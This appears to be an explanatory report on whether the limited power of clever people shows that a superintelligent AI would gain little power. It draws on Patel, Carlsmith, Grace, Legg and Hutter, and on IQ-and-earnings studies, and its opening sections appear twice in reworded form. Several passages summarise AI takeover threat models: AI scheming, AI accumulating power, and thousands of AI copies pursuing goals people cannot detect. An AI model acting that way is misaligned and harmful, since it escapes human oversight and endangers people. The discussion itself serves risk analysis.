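# Does human achievement show how much an AI could do with intelligence alone?

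## What is the dispute, and what do "intelligence" and "power" mean in it?

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that an AI much more intelligent than people would also become much more powerful than people. Sceptics reply that brilliant people generally don't govern countries or own the largest companies, and that if intelligence gives people so little power, it might give a machine little too. The argument matters most for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has observed how such a system fares in the world, so both sides keep going back to the very long record of how clever people fare.

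In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay of 16 May, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could be defined more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people do not have the most of that skill: "The physicists are not running the world." Patel guesses that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract skill than with height, though he offers no data.

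The claim that intelligence leads to power is close to empty on the broad definition of intelligence, because the two are then nearly the same thing. On the narrow definition the claim has content, but it needs evidence, and the evidence from people looks discouraging.

Developers are now making AI systems more intelligent by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding. Patel doubts that this kind of intelligence has much to do with power, which he thinks comes mostly from authority and trust. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

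### The objection in steps

The sceptical argument runs roughly like this:

1. Among humans, greater intelligence brings little additional power.
2. AI systems are gaining intelligence.
3. What greater intelligence does for humans is a good guide to what it would do for an AI.
4. So AI systems need not gain much power as they become more intelligent.

Sceptics tend to leave step 3 unstated, but the argument needs it because step 1 is about people and step 4 is about machines. Step 4 is also a weak conclusion, because "need not" allows for an AI that does gain power. A person who worries about AI can accept step 4 without worrying any less. Reassurance would require the stronger conclusion that AI systems probably will not gain much power, which needs steps 1 and 3 to be well supported and not merely plausible. Patel does not draw that conclusion himself, since he expects automated firms to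 outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways.

Some people accept step 1 but dispute step 3, using what this report calls the cooperation reply. They argue that clever people achieve little alone because almost anything large takes other people's labour, money, votes or obedience, and cleverness helps only modestly in getting those. An AI might not need them. A reader who commented on Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a system far more capable than humanity that runs as thousands of copies, nearly identical except for their immediate context, and pursues goals that people would find hard to block or even detect. If such a system is possible, the physicists' lack of power comes from their need to recruit other people, and it doesn't show that an AI would lack power too.

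The proxy reply is an objection to step 1. A proxy is something we measure in place of what we want to know, and the sceptic uses success as a proxy for intelligence. The sceptic looks at who got to the top, judges how intelligent they seem, and infers how much intelligence helps. But who gets to the top also depends on luck, inherited position, ambition, and whether a person wanted to be there. For example, a physicist who holds no political office may never have run for one. So the record may be too noisy to support step 1, even if step 1 is true.

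Luck complicates the argument for both sides. In *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong uses it to argue for the sceptical side. Millions of people are about as intelligent as a famous entrepreneur but nowhere near as successful, so crediting the entrepreneur's intelligence is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the winners. That seems right, but if most winners succeed by chance, looking at them is also a bad way to find out that intelligence doesn't matter much.

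Someone can accept both replies, believing that dependence on others holds clever people back and that the record is noisy. But the replies support different conclusions. If the cooperation reply is right, an AI that still needs people will run into human limits, and an AI that does not need them may go a good deal further. One can check this by asking what AI systems still need people for. The proxy reply leads to no prediction about AI. It removes one reason for calm but does not show that alarm is justified, so anyone who accepts it has to look for evidence elsewhere.

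The proxy reply, if taken very far, conflicts somewhat with the cooperation reply. If the record is so noisy that it contains no pattern, there is no pattern for the cooperation reply to explain. The cooperation reply would then have to rest on its account of how people get large projects done, which doesn't depend on test scores.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

The sense of "intelligence" with the longest scientific history is whatever IQ tests measure. Alfred Binet built the first modern test in 1905 out of thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights. The "quotient" came from William Stern, who divided a child's mental age by their actual age. Multiplied by 100, this gave a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old an IQ of 120. Modern test-makers instead fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation (the typical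 spread around the mean) of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115 and roughly 2% above 130.

Psychologists treat these scores as estimates of the general factor, or *g*. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and Charles Spearman gave the name *g* to what these positive correlations have in common. It is a statistical summary of how people differ, and nobody has found a single thing in the brain that corresponds to it.

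An IQ score only ranks a person against other people. If everyone became twice as able overnight, the average IQ would still be 100. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that this makes the scale nearly useless for machines, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude. An AI "with an IQ of 1,000" would be sixty standard deviations above the mean, and the number would be meaningless because no people score anywhere near it.

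The broader sense of "intelligence" is the one that caused problems for Patel. Legg and Hutter reviewed a long list of psychologists' definitions and summarized them this way: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." On this definition, reasoning and memory count only because they help an agent achieve its goals, and charm, nerve or a feel for office politics would count for the same reason. Not everybody in the AI risk debate uses the word this broadly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and says in a footnote that he does not mean "optimization power" or the ability to achieve objectives.

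The most exact sense is the one that Legg and Hutter get by turning their summary into mathematics. They picture an agent that takes actions, receives observations in return, and with each observation also receives a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In one of their examples two coins are tossed again and again, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and it keeps the coins when it guesses right. The agent is the guesser and the environment is everything on the other side: the coins, the tossing and the rule for paying out. Their measure of the agent's intelligence is

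$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1;
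- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets, and each extra bit of complexity halves it;
- $\sum$ tells us to add up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of one-eighth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Under it, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in the simple ones. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked so far would score higher.

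Nobody can compute the score exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because changing the weights can change which of two agents scores higher. Nor does anyone know where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter allow that humans may not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

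### What becomes of Stalin

The formula is impractical, but it helps with Patel's puzzle. Every agent faces the same environments, so an agent's job title, army and secret police belong to $\mu$, not $\pi$. Comparing Stalin with a physicist by this measure would require putting the physicist in Stalin's post with Stalin's aims, putting Stalin in the physicist's post, and doing the same across an enormous range of other situations. Stalin's actual career is one run through one environment, which was so complicated that its weight in the sum is minute. For the same reason, an agent could have an excellent score and still lose a power struggle in a politburo.

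The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a less technical fix in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of October 2008, which was to divide what an agent brings about by the resources it needed. His *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a similar definition from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, on which intelligence is the best use of limited resources, including time. A dictator who gets his way through a whole state apparatus then looks much less impressive. I doubt this fully solves the puzzle, because Stalin's achievement was to acquire a state apparatus that he did not start out with.

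## What is the dispute, and what do "intelligence" and "power" mean in it?

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that an AI much more intelligent than people would also become much more powerful. Sceptics reply that brilliant people are not, on the whole, the ones who govern countries or own the largest companies. If intelligence brings people so little power, they argue, it might bring a machine little too. The argument matters most for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has observed how such a system fares in the world, so both sides keep going back to the long record of how clever people fare.

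In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay of 16 May, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could be defined more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people do not have the most of that skill. As Patel writes, "The physicists are not running the world." He guesses that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract skill than with height, though he offers no data.

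The puzzle is a problem for anyone who thinks that intelligence leads to power. On the broad definition, the two are nearly the same thing, so the claim that one produces the other is almost a tautology. The claim is substantive on the narrow definition, but then it needs evidence, and the evidence from people looks discouraging.

Developers are currently making AI systems more intelligent by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding. Patel doubts that this kind of intelligence has much to do with power, which he thinks comes mostly from authority and trust. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

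### The objection in steps

The sceptical argument runs roughly like this:

1. Among humans, greater intelligence brings little additional power.
2. AI systems are gaining intelligence.
3. What greater intelligence does for humans is a good guide to what it would do for an AI.
4. So AI systems need not gain much power as they become more intelligent.

Sceptics tend to leave step 3 unstated, but the argument needs it because step 1 is about people and step 4 is about machines. Step 4 is also quite a weak claim. "Need not" allows for an AI that does gain power, so a person who worries about AI can accept step 4 without worrying any less. To reassure them, the argument would have to show that AI systems probably will not gain much power, which would require good evidence for steps 1 and 3. Patel himself does not draw that conclusion, since he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else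 in ordinary capitalist ways.

Some critics accept step 1 but dispute step 3. Their argument, the cooperation reply, is that clever people achieve little alone because almost anything large takes other people's labour, money, votes or obedience, and cleverness helps only modestly in getting those. An AI might not need them. A commenter on Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a system far more capable than humanity that runs as thousands of copies, nearly identical except for their immediate context, and pursues goals in ways that people would find hard to block or even detect. If such a system is possible, the physicists' lack of power reflects their need to recruit other people and doesn't show that an AI would lack power too.

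The proxy reply is an objection to step 1. The sceptic uses success as a proxy for intelligence, which means measuring success in place of intelligence. But who gets to the top also depends on luck, inherited position, ambition, and whether a person wanted to be there. For example, a physicist who never ran for office should not be counted as having failed to win one. So the record may be too noisy to support step 1, even if step 1 is true.

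Luck makes human success weak evidence for either side. In *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong makes the sceptical argument that crediting a famous entrepreneur's success to intelligence is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the winners. Millions of people are about as intelligent but nowhere near as successful. That seems right as far as it goes, but if most winners owe their success to luck, looking at them is also a bad way to show that intelligence doesn't matter much.

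Someone can believe both that dependence on others holds clever people back and that the record is noisy, but the two replies support different conclusions. The cooperation reply implies that an AI that still needs people will run into human limits, and that one that doesn't need them may go a good deal further. One can check this by asking what AI systems still need people for. The proxy reply implies no prediction about AI. It removes a reason for calm but is not itself a reason for alarm, so anyone it convinces has to look for evidence elsewhere.

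The proxy reply, if taken to an extreme, conflicts somewhat with the cooperation reply. If the record is so noisy that it contains no pattern, the cooperation reply has nothing to explain and would have to rest on its account of how people get large projects done, which does not depend on test scores.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

The sense of "intelligence" with the longest scientific history is whatever IQ tests measure. Alfred Binet built the first modern test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights. The "quotient" came from William Stern, who divided a child's mental age by their actual age. Multiplied by 100, this gave a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old an IQ of 120. Modern test-makers instead fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of 15,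 so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and roughly 2% score above 130.

Psychologists often take these scores as estimates of the general factor, or *g*. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at other kinds, and Charles Spearman called this pattern of positive correlations *g*. *g* is a statistical summary of how people differ, and researchers know little about what causes it.

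An IQ score only ranks a person against other people. If everyone became twice as able overnight, the average IQ would still be 100. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that this makes the scale a poor fit for machines, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude. An AI "with an IQ of 1,000" would be sixty standard deviations above the mean, and the number would be meaningless because there are no people at that level to compare the AI with.

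Patel's trouble came from the broader sense. Legg and Hutter review ten psychologists' definitions and summarize them this way: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." On this definition, reasoning and memory count only because they help an agent achieve its goals, so charm, nerve or a feel for office politics would count too. Not everyone in the AI risk debate wants to use the word this broadly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and adds in a footnote that he does not mean "optimization power" or the achieving of objectives.

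The most exact sense is the one that Legg and Hutter get by turning their summary into mathematics. They picture an agent that takes actions, receives observations in return, and with each observation also receives a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it keeps the coins when it guesses right. The agent is the guesser, and the environment is everything on the other side: the coins, the tossing and the rule for paying out. Their measure of the agent's intelligence is

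$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1;
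- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets, and each extra bit of complexity halves it;
- $\sum$ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of one-eighth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. With this weighting, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in the simple ones. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked so far would score higher.

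Nobody can compute the score exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because changing the weights can change how two agents rank. Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale, either. Legg and Hutter leave open the possibility that humans do not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

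### What becomes of Stalin

Although the formula is impractical, it helps with Patel's puzzle. Every agent faces the same environments, so an agent's job title, army and secret police belong to the environment $\mu$, not to the agent $\pi$. Comparing Stalin with a physicist by this measure would mean putting the physicist in Stalin's post with Stalin's aims, putting Stalin in the physicist's post, and then doing the same for an enormous range of other situations. Stalin's career was one run through one environment, and that environment was so complicated that its weight in the sum is minute. An agent could therefore have an excellent score and still lose a power struggle in a politburo.

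The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a less technical repair. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post from October 2008, he proposed dividing what an agent brings about by the resources it needed. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes a similar definition from Kurzweil, on which intelligence is the best use of limited resources, including time. By this measure, a dictator who gets his way through a whole state apparatus looks much less impressive. This probably does not resolve the puzzle entirely, because Stalin did not start out with a state apparatus, and his achievement was acquiring one.

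Even if intelligence could be measured perfectly, a high score would not guarantee success. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no, so after a few rounds any sensible player says yes every time. But the player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say no in that round and live. The intelligent player dies despite making the better choice given the available information.

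Raw intelligence, success and power are different things. Raw intelligence is a mind's own ability to reason, learn and solve problems, leaving aside its resources, position and helpers. Success is what an agent attains, such as income, office, discoveries or wealth. Power is the ability to bring about large changes in the world, including by getting others to act. For example, a child who inherits a throne may have power without much raw intelligence.

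Arguments about AI go wrong when the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through. One example is the argument that physicists are the most intelligent people but do not run the world, so a superintelligence, which would be more intelligent still, would not run it either. Applied to physicists, "intelligent" means good at the sort of thing IQ tests measure. If "superintelligence" means a system better than any human at achieving its goals, whatever they are, then the example of physicists is irrelevant. Such a system would be better than any politician at running the world if that were among its goals. Alarmed people make the same mistake in reverse when they argue that an AI that outscores everyone on reasoning tests will get what it wants, because intelligence is the ability to get what you want.

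### Why the step matters for AI risk

Many arguments that AI could take over from humanity depend on a step from intelligence to power. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), sets out the standard case in three parts before looking for gaps in it. The case is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future. The takeover might be quick, through extraordinary technology or scheming, or gradual, as AI systems accumulate power and resources "because of the AI having far greater intelligence". Without some link of that kind between intelligence and power, AI systems could have bad goals but no means of acting on them.

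Carlsmith's version of the argument has six premises, and he put the chance of the whole catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% a year later. He avoids Patel's dilemma by relying very little on the word "intelligence". His first premise requires systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power in today's world, and his examples include political strategy and persuasion as well as science and engineering. The physicists are not a counterexample, since few of them are among the world's best persuaders. But the argument still needs evidence that AI systems will become good at such tasks, and progress in coding is not enough to show that.

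Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar approach in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they define intelligence by capabilities, whatever inner processes produce them, and observe that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* they ask readers to think of a machine that foresees events and steers them towards an outcome, rather than of "artificial book smarts". Under that definition, it is nearly a truism that a superintelligence would be powerful. This moves the factual question to step 2, where it becomes whether the systems that developers are building are gaining intelligence in that sense.

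Comparisons between species do not settle how much power a given lead in intelligence brings. Carlsmith finds them suggestive, but points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, suggests that among agents close to the top of his scale, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or holds power. The returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves for a given increase in it, could therefore be far larger across a narrow gap than across a wide one.

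## Why are the most successful people not the most intelligent?

Two equally intelligent people can differ greatly in success. One may inherit a company, while the other inherits debts, falls ill at thirty, or would rather prove theorems than hold political office. The proxy reply builds on such cases, where success is a poor guide both to how intelligent people are and to how much their intelligence helped them.

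We also can't learn much from a single career, since nobody can rerun Stalin's life a thousand times to see how often he would gain power. But researchers can test tens of thousands of people when they are young and see how they fared decades later. Across a group that large, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and any average advantage from intelligence becomes visible.

### How strong the link is

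*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015), a sociology dissertation, includes the broadest summary, a pooled analysis of studies that followed people over time. IQ correlated 0.56 with how far people got in education (59 studies, about 85,000 people), 0.43 with the level of their occupation (45 studies, about 72,000 people) and 0.20 with their income (31 studies, about 59,000 people). Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. IQ statistically accounts for about 31% of the differences between people in education, 18% in occupation and 4% in income, which are the squares of the correlations.

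Four percent is low, but income is hard to predict from anything. In the same dissertation, parents' income correlates 0.20 with a person's own income, father's occupation 0.19, extroversion 0.10 and conscientiousness 0.07. Level of education, the best predictor listed, correlates only 0.29. So IQ predicts income about as well as parents' income or father's occupation does, and better than the personality traits do, but most of the variation in income has some other source.

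A correlation doesn't show that intelligence caused the success. Strenze distinguishes three explanations. The first is that intelligent people may be better at solving problems in life and work. The second is that a good home may produce both high test scores and good careers, in which case intelligence does little by itself. The third is that schools and employers may select people by their test scores, so that high scorers get ahead whatever the tests measure. Many studies have checked the second explanation by adjusting for family background, such as parents' education, occupation and income, and the number of siblings. IQ usually remains a significant predictor after the adjustment, and so does family background, which suggests that both matter. Researchers have done very little direct work on the third explanation. It is relevant to AI because any part of the correlation that comes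 from selection by test scores wouldn't carry over to an AI that doesn't go through that selection.

Job performance reflects intelligence more directly, but estimates of the correlation between the two have fallen. For years the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It included an upward correction for range restriction, which occurs because employers hire the applicants who look best. The people whose work gets rated are then more alike in ability than the applicants were, and this shrinks the correlation. Height would likewise predict little in a basketball league where everyone is two metres tall. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that reviewers had applied the same correction to every study, even where it was not warranted, and put the figure at 0.31. *A Contemporary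 Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only data from this century and arrived at 0.22.

Critics call the revision premature and say it depends on too many subjective decisions. Even so, a fall from 0.51 to 0.22 is large for a number that researchers had regarded as settled, though nobody in the dispute puts it at zero. According to HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor of job performance.

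These numbers also vary with time and place. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) matched the conscription tests of half a million Finnish men to their tax records. Among men in their late thirties, the economic value of cognitive skills fell between 2001 and 2015, while the value of non-cognitive skills rose. Human biology cannot have changed much in fourteen years, so the payoff to intelligence seems to depend a good deal on the economy.

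### What a modest correlation implies at the extremes

Suppose that intelligence and success correlate at 0.3, and that both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal, which means roughly that their relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, though it lies within the range above. For a person who is $s$ standard deviations above average in success, the expected intelligence, also in standard deviations, is

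$$E[I \mid S = s] = r \, s$$

where $r$ is the correlation. A person who is one in a million in success is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected intelligence is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 121. That is a bright person, of the kind one would meet several times a day in a university. There is plenty of scatter around that average. About 27% of these enormously successful people would have an IQ above 130, compared with 2% of the population, and about one in fifteen would score below 100.

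The same formula also predicts success from intelligence. A person who is one in a million in intelligence has an IQ of about 171, and their expected success is 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, near the 92nd percentile. They would typically have a good job and a comfortable house but would not be famous.

Other correlations give different answers, and the table includes the ones from Strenze.

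| Correlation with intelligence | Example | Expected IQ of someone one in a million in success | Expected success of someone one in a million in intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Income | 114 | 83rd percentile |
| 0.30 | Illustration | 121 | 92nd percentile |
| 0.43 | Occupation | 131 | 98th percentile |
| 0.56 | Education | 140 | Above the 99th percentile |

In a world of eight billion people, 8,000 are one in a million in intelligence and 8,000 are one in a million in success. If the correlation between intelligence and success were 0.3, two or three people would be on both lists. If the two were unrelated, the expected number would be less than a hundredth of a person. With the 0.3 correlation, someone on the intelligence list would be about 310 times as likely as a random member of the population to be on the success list. But almost nobody on the success list would be on the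 intelligence list, so an observer who looked only at the most successful people might wrongly conclude that intelligence is useless.

We would expect to see what Patel describes about physicists in such a world, but we would also see it if intelligence mattered half as much, or not at all. The absence of geniuses from high office therefore can't establish step 1 of the sceptical argument, that greater intelligence brings people little additional power. To find out how much power it brings, we have to look at people who did not reach the top as well as those who did.

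### Do the best-paid people stop being more intelligent?

In the model, expected intelligence keeps rising with success, even at the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) tested this on 59,387 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test at 18 or 19. The study followed them through eleven years of work centred on the age of 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Differences in occupational prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023).

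The authors had expected something like this. They attribute the highest positions largely to family resources and luck, with early lucky breaks leading to further ones. But their data do not show this directly, because a flat line is evidence that measured ability does not separate the top earners, not evidence of what does.

The finding has also been hard to replicate. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using the same ages and a similar test. The curves relating ability to earnings are very similar in the two countries below the top tenth of earners, but above that point the Swedish curve flattens and the Finnish one gets steeper. Finnish men in the top 1% of earnings were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and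 Terviö then extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country, and found the same steepening. Their abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. The tax systems may lead top earners to take their income in different forms, since entrepreneurs can often turn earnings into capital gains, which don't count as wages. Or some future high earners in Sweden may not have tried very hard on the army's compulsory test. He does not sound convinced by either explanation, and he cannot think why the two economies would reward ability so differently.

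The researchers disagree about how test scores change with pay across the top few percentiles of earners. This matters less to the dispute about AI than it seems to. In Sweden, scores level off among high earners at about one standard deviation above the mean. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners score about one standard deviation above men with median earnings. In all three countries, then, the best-paid men are clearly brighter than average but, as a group, far from genius.

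Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how intelligent people in Sweden are at each level of earnings, but the question about AI depends on how much people achieve at each level of intelligence. If a few jobs pay millions and go more or less at random to fairly bright people, ability will be flat across the highest incomes even though every extra point of ability improves a person's chances of a good income.

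Researchers who test whether more ability keeps helping don't find a ceiling. Terviö found that average earnings rose with test scores at every level, and somewhat faster near the top. He also cites a Finnish study of patents in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visuospatial test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris analyzed four long-running British and American studies with more than 48,000 participants. They found no point at which more ability stopped helping, and no real evidence that it did harm.

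None of this is strong evidence about extreme intelligence. The Swedish army's scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 9 was designed to cover roughly the top 4% of people, so a man with an IQ of 127 would get the same score as one with an IQ of 170. The finding of "no ceiling" therefore applies only to the range in which the tests can tell people apart. Even the largest samples include very few people with one-in-a-million intelligence.

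### Where real incomes depart from the model

In the straight-line model, the poorest 1% should be as far below the median earner in intelligence as the richest 1% are above. In the Finnish and Norwegian data, the top percentile scores about one standard deviation above median earners, but the bottom percentile scores only about half a standard deviation below them. Terviö thinks that the lowest earners include able people who fell ill or moved abroad without registering the move. Men of any intelligence can have a recorded income near zero, but hardly anyone reaches the top 1% through a comparable accident in the records.

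Ability also varies less among the highest earners. Among Finnish men in the lower half of the earnings distribution, the middle half of ability scores spans about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with only 0.9 at the very top. According to the joint paper, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, almost no top earners have the lowest scores, while some high scorers earn very little. A certain level of ability seems close to necessary for the best-paid jobs but far from sufficient, which looks more like an entry requirement than a steady rise in pay with intelligence.

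Pay can also change for reasons unrelated to who does the work. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, used Swedish records to study finance, where wages had grown extraordinarily. They found no sign that the industry's workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top. Incomes also don't fit a bell curve, because a few people earn hundreds of times the median, whereas no one is hundreds of standard deviations above the mean in ability. Using income ranks instead avoids part of this problem but ignores how far apart the top earners are.

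Advantages can also compound. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu modelled this in 2012, and Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their model. Each simulated agent has a level of skill and goes through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. When this effect is weak, the number of successes is a good indicator of skill, but when it is strong, the agents with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with somewhat fewer. This is mostly because exceptionally skilled agents are rare and moderately skilled agents are common, so lucky agents of moderate skill outnumber the exceptionally skilled at the very top. An early success also can't help exceptionally skilled agents much, since they were going to succeed anyway.

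The resulting curve resembles the Swedish one. But Denrell and Liu argue that extreme success is a bad sign of skill only when it requires luck. When skill alone can produce it, extreme success is a good sign of skill. Winning a long chess tournament is therefore much better evidence of skill than winning a lottery jackpot.

### What a simulation of luck can prove

*Talent vs Luck* (2018), by Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Emanuele Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda, describes a better-known simulation, in which a thousand people spend forty years in a square world. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital. Talent is scored from 0 to 1 and follows a bell curve centred on 0.6, with most people within 0.1 of that. Lucky and unlucky events drift around the square at random. An unlucky event halves the capital of anyone it hits. A lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent,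 so someone with a talent of 0.7 benefits from seven in ten lucky events on average.

In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the richest person had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average, and ended with 2,560 units after eight more doublings than halvings. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units after four more halvings than doublings.

The simulation shows that a very unequal distribution of wealth can arise from a fairly equal distribution of talent, and that the richest person in such a world can easily be mediocre. This is a good reason not to infer brilliance from a fortune. The simulation is also often cited as evidence that luck matters more than talent in real life, but it can't show this because it contains no data about real lives. How much talent matters in the model depends on what its designers allowed talent to do. Talented people in it cannot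 avoid unlucky events, look for lucky ones, buy insurance, or notice that they are in a bad part of the square. Talent only raises the chance of using an opportunity that has already arrived, and because most people's talents are close together, being more talented usually raises that chance only slightly.

The model's winners would be much more talented if talent halved the number of unlucky events, or if some agents had ten times as much talent as others. A modeller could make either change without learning anything new about the world, so we can't learn from the model what a much more capable agent would achieve.

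### Executives, politicians and *Competent Elites*

There are fewer data on powerful people than on high earners, and Sweden again has the best records. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the military tests of more than a million men to data on who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large firm was well above average in cognitive ability but not exceptional, in about the top sixth of the population. He was in about the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. For every chief executive of a large firm, more than a hundred men in managerial jobs had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive but never ran a large firm.

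*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Swedish politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented, both in cognitive ability and in an assessment of leadership potential. The difference remained when family background was taken into account, so it is not just that clever families produce politicians. The finding may not extend to countries unlike Sweden, which is a stable democracy with strong parties, and there are no comparable records for dictators.

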